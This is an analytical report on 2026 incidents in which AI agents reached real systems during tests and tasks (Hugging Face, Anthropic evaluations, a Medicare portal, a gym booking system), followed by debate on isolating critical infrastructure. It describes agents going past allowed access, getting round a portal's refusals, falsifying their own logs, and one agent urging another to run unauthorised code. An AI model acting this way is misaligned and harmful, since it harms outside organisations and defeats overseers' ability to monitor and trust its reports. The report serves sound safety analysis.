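The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they tried. Developers could reduce the pressure to look for a way around the rules by rewarding agents for reporting that they are stuck, but a secure barrier would still be needed.

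Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had to let AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, read most of the records. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. They found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the cases examined, always on a small scale. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to supervise agents by reading their logs, which must be kept where the agents can't change them.

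### Three organisations reached by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and should break into a fictional target. The internet connection was on because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests, so the models reached the real systems without escaping from anything.

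In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour, including one at a security company. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the models' task was to attack something, but it shows why a developer might test for months without noticing such a failure.

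The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model, recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. The newest model, an unreleased research model, stopped on its own. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

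Anthropic also regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' goals. That description fits the model that stopped, and at least arguably the one that misjudged its surroundings. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept attacking a company it had identified as real. A correct network setting would have prevented all three incidents, but it should not be the only safeguard.

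### A government portal and a gym class

The Australian case is different because the agent was supposed to use the web. On 18 June, during an internal OpenAI test, it was researching public spending on medicine and requested information from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some requests. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent then reached files that were not public, which deputy prime minister Richard Marles described by saying it "scaled the fence".

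Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* says the agent also wrote files to an internal server. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's visits to three other government sites appeared entirely normal.

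OpenAI's WebGPT could hardly have done this in 2021, because it could only search and read. The portal shows why reading the web is hard to separate from acting on it once an agent can write and send its own requests.

Only one of these cases involved an ordinary user's assistant. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) gave more detail about the agent that had removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user wanted places in gym classes. The agent changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it could not undo the removal. ASD repeated its May advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and told businesses to expect agents to find and exploit flaws in their websites.

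Almost anyone would consider booking a gym class a low-risk task. The user could have required approval for every change, but the booking system could have provided better protection. A well-built system prevents one customer from removing another, whoever or whatever sends the command, just as the controller in the apartment block's basement rejects a dangerous setting regardless of its source.

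| Case | What developers or users meant to allow | What the agent reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Nothing outside the test | Servers, credentials and internal data | Some private data taken |
| Anthropic's tests | Nothing outside the test | Systems of three organisations | Live data exposed, harmful software run on 15 systems |
| Medicare portal | Research on the web | Non-public files | Statistics and file names seen |
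| Gym booking | Booking classes for one customer | Another customer's place on a waiting list | One customer lost the place |

### Which warnings the cases support

Bengio warned in 2023 that a superhuman AI might break into other computers. Models lacked the skill at the time, but that is no longer an objection to his warning, since models well short of superhuman in most respects carried out the Hugging Face attack. An owner can still decide what an agent may do, but that decision protects other people only if the barrier around the agent is strong enough to contain it.

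The cases also support Wiener's point that an off switch is useless to an owner who doesn't know he should use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents on any day in July, but it didn't know that it should.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the affected organisation found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 10 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by itself |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September, from OpenAI |
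| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | From 27 July, from Anthropic |

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare case and another 30 to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says the company attributed the 30-day delay to checking the facts. OpenAI then sent its report to a public mailbox, and the agency responsible took five more days to alert ASD. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays in Canberra. Anthropic could reach only two of its three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

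Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. When the agents' activity crashed an internal service in early July, the managers who dealt with it did not know how significant those messages were. They repaired the service and resumed the tests.

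Whittaker's and Willison's warnings get less support, because nobody had given these agents private accounts and no outsider had hijacked them. But the agents did something close to hijacking one another. OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Prompt injection may therefore occur without a human attacker if agents read what other agents write.

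These incidents are weak evidence for Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until people release it. The agents falsified some records, but they were trying to score better on the test they were taking, and they did this openly enough that investigators could read about it in the agents' reasoning.

### Tegmark and Hinton on what comes next

Max Tegmark, whose 2023 rules had included not connecting powerful AI to the internet, responded to the Hugging Face attack in late July in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. He accepted that the attack had not caused enormous harm but called it a "canary in the coal mine". In his view, it showed that AI systems now have their own goals and go out into the world to pursue them.

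The investigations since then support the second half of that claim better than the first. Anthropic saw no evidence in its cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. At OpenAI, some agents did stop working on their tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group, but these goals came from the test they were trying to pass. Samuel would have called them subsidiary intentions, and they were enough to lead an agent to get into somebody else's servers.

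Tegmark wants governments to treat AI companies like restaurants and drug makers, which cannot sell a product until it meets safety standards. He also wants a ban on AI that improves itself without human involvement. A rule about releasing products would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the main model behind it was for internal use. The attack also began in safety tests, so a law that required more of them could lead to more such incidents unless it set standards for the tests as well. Anthropic has similarly concluded that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in.

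Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal opinion, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. Many people share her view that it was a major warning, and OpenAI itself uses the phrase "warning shot". Her suggestion that it might be the last is a forecast, and the Medicare disclosure a few weeks later was already another warning.

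According to Mediafax, Geoffrey Hinton told *The Guardian* in November that the recent incidents were comparable to Three Mile Island, and that an event on the scale of Chernobyl could follow by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He had in mind an attack that used AI to cause huge power blackouts or stop the financial system for a week. He wants compulsory testing and independent evaluation before release. But in TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, he says his gut feeling is that "we're still in control".

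The comparison with Three Mile Island fits in one respect, because warning signs preceded both accidents. Engineers had seen a similar failure at the Davis-Besse plant about 18 months before Three Mile Island, but their warning never reached the people who needed it. At OpenAI, the first signs appeared about six weeks before the accident.

But causing a blackout would take much more than the agents did in these incidents. They attacked ordinary computers, and nothing they did shows that they could operate a substation or defeat its separate safety controls. An attacker would also need a model this capable without the usual safeguards. That second obstacle seems temporary, because OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

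In November, Microsoft, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency all had outages within a week. Respekt's *Co říkají uvězněná letadla o éře umělé inteligence* cautions that nobody had established whether any of them was an attack. According to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, which summarises an analysis by the *Financial Times*, American officials linked some of the outages to hurried software updates. AI tools are finding flaws faster than administrators can safely repair them. If the officials are right, AI may have contributed to the disruption even if none of the outages was an attack.

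### Sceptical replies

In the same analysis, Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, warned that talk of catastrophes caused by fully independent AI can distract people from cyberattacks that are already happening. He said the danger was less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. Charl van der Walt of Orange Cyberdefense said that AI exposes security problems rather than creating them. Some of the attacks his team had tracked in 2026 did not involve AI, and none of the attacks it analysed was fully automated.

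His team's figures partly support him. The team counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average growth of 36% a year. It counted about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of 10,000, which is 41% higher than in 2025. Growth is therefore only slightly faster than before AI tools became common. However, a count of extortion cases would miss an attack meant to cause a blackout, and it treats a breach at a hospital the same as one at a furniture shop.

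Stuart Geiger, who studies data ethics at the University of California, San Diego, worries about people's trust in AI. In KPBS's *Could AI really lead to the end of humanity?*, he says he is less afraid of an AI taking over nuclear plants than of an operator holding a phone up to the control panel and asking a chatbot what is going on. He thinks predictions of extinction distract people from such present dangers.

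Geiger's operator is hypothetical, and Geiger did not say how often this happens. Still, the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions show that training does not protect people from bad advice. Geiger's example is also a problem for every proposal to isolate equipment, because the phone needs no connection to the plant. The operator reads the panel to it and carries out its answer. An employer can forbid phones in the control room, but an operator who is short of time and badly trained will still want help.

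Geiger compares OpenAI's conduct to taking a rabid dog to a park without a leash and then denying responsibility, and he does not conclude that AI companies need less regulation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, is more forgiving. He says in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. But a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite he did not intend, so a lack of malice settles little about OpenAI's liability.

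Geiger also wants every AI system to have an emergency stop, as factory machinery has had since the 19th century. This is sensible for a machine with an operator beside it, but at OpenAI nobody knew there was an emergency.

### A proposal to take vital systems off public networks

Chalmers and Bostrom had considered isolating the AI, but Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, would isolate the systems it might attack. *Firma řízená agenty*, an October report in the Czech magazine Computertrends, describes his argument that making AI models trustworthy is a research problem that could take any amount of time to solve, while limiting what they can reach is an engineering problem with known solutions.

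Vaughan would disconnect only systems whose takeover could endanger many lives:

- control of the power grid
- water supply and sewage treatment
- settlement of payments between banks
- air traffic control
- emergency dispatch centres
- command of weapons

Everything else would stay online. His first rule is that nothing may enter the isolated systems from outside. They would communicate over private lines, and any data that had to leave would pass through a data diode. American nuclear plants already have to separate their reactor safety systems this way. His second rule is to keep AI out of the isolated networks, because an air gap does not protect against a system the operator has installed.

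The Hugging Face attack doesn't undermine the first rule because, as Vaughan points out, OpenAI's computers were not behind an air gap. They were shared cloud machines with internet access switched off in software, and the agents got out through an internal service that OpenAI had left connected so the agents could install software. But the same thing could happen at a waterworks. Somebody will want a small exception for updates or for a supplier's engineer, and after ten years the isolated network may have several such exceptions.

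Vaughan's reply to the cost objection is that energy companies own so much unused fibre-optic cable along their power lines that they rent it out. This is a good answer for a national grid company, but it doesn't help a small town with one technician, three wells and a water tower on a hill.

Suppose, with invented figures, that disconnecting the town's waterworks costs $15,000 a year in extra site visits, and that a successful attack would cost $500,000. If disconnection prevents the attack, it pays for itself once the yearly chance of an attack exceeds

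$15,000 / $500,000 = 3%.

With a one-way link, the technician could still read the tank levels at home and would drive out only to change something, which might cut the cost to $5,000. A utility that expects residents to bear most of the loss will act only if the chance of attack is much higher.

| Arrangement | Cost a year | Break-even chance if the utility counts the whole loss | Break-even chance if it counts only $100,000 |
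|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | $15,000 | 3% | 15% |
| One-way link | $5,000 | 1% | 5% |

The difference between the last two columns is Schneier's externality, and it suggests that the state should pay for at least some of the work. The table omits the drawbacks of losing remote maintenance. A supplier who cannot log in may take two days to arrive during a storm, and equipment that nobody updates keeps its flaws, although fewer people can reach them.

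Disconnection also wouldn't protect finance enough to address Hinton's warning. Banks can settle payments with one another over private lines, and the US Federal Reserve still uses such lines. But bank customers pay through apps and websites, which would stay online under Vaughan's plan. An attack on these apps and websites could leave people unable to buy food even if the settlement system still worked.

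A forecast in Computertrends' *Chybující AI?* supports the second rule. Wam Voster, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, expects that by 2028 a misconfigured AI system will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. For example, a model that balances a power grid might misclassify high demand as instability and disconnect whole regions. This mechanism is plausible, and no air gap would prevent it, though a consultant's prediction is not evidence that it will happen.

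A complete ban on AI inside these networks still seems too broad. It would exclude small models that predict pump failures, though operators could run many of these outside the network on data sent through a data diode. Losing AI that adjusts equipment directly would matter more. Voster would allow such AI, provided that authorised staff can override it.

### The attack on Minnesota's water systems

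On 26 and 27 July, while the AI companies were investigating their agents, somebody attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Braham's water plant stopped working, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Plymouth lost contact with equipment at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and its staff ran them by hand. The attack affected automatic controls in two other cities, but their services continued. By 28 July the state knew of no remaining requests for residents to change how they used their drinking water.

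Vaughan says the attackers did not need AI, because the controllers were connected to the internet through mobile modems with very weak protection. His explanation is plausible, but officials have not said how the attackers got in or who they were. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Tenable suspect a group linked to Iran. They also say that small utilities usually lack specialised security staff and often rely on consumer software for remote access.

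If Vaughan is right, following his first rule would have made a difference in Minnesota, but an owner's caution about AI would not have. He argues that AI makes the same weakness more dangerous because finding one badly configured machine used to take weeks of skilled work, which protected utilities, and AI has removed that protection. He cites an attack in Taiwan in July, in which up to eight agents, with almost no human help, hit the government's email, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. If his account is accurate, van der Walt's sample leaves out at least one kind of attack that matters.

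The official advice stops short of permanent disconnection. On 28 July, CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain and Canada published *CI Fortify – Advice for Isolating Vital Systems*, which tells operators to prepare to separate essential equipment from other networks and keep it running by hand or through alternative controls. National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) notes that the advice applies during attacks or "periods of increased cyber threat". But CISA urged water companies to take down systems that anyone could reach from the internet (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*).

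Temporary isolation preserves the savings from remote work during quiet periods, but it depends on a timely warning. Minnesota's utilities had one four days earlier, on 22 July, when CISA updated its alert about attacks on industrial controllers. A large company with a security team could have acted on it over a weekend, but a town's only technician may never have read it. Permanent isolation therefore suits small utilities better, even though they can least afford the extra visits.

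The attack also forced Plymouth to work without connections. Plymouth coped because its staff could still go to the equipment and operate it. In terms of the shutdown formula, the city had kept *C* low. A utility that had replaced those staff with an AI system would have had to either stay on a compromised network or disconnect and lose its pumps.

### What the companies stopped doing

Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of a problem. OpenAI restricted access to the model behind the attack, delayed its largest training runs, and promised stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and much more monitoring of agents' reasoning. In September it announced a pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only once OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

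OpenAI withheld tools that the models could have used, which is restraint in a strict sense. The pause also shows that a developer can tolerate a shutdown when the systems are its own experiments and few customers depend on them yet. But OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, outsiders have no simple way to check, and its pause does not bind competitors.

Developers test models to learn what they can do before release, so a company that pauses testing but keeps building will know less about its next model than about its last. Anthropic's answer is to keep testing and to guard the test environment as carefully as a live system. For a model that is good at attacking computers, that means building the barrier first and having people try to break it before the model has the chance.
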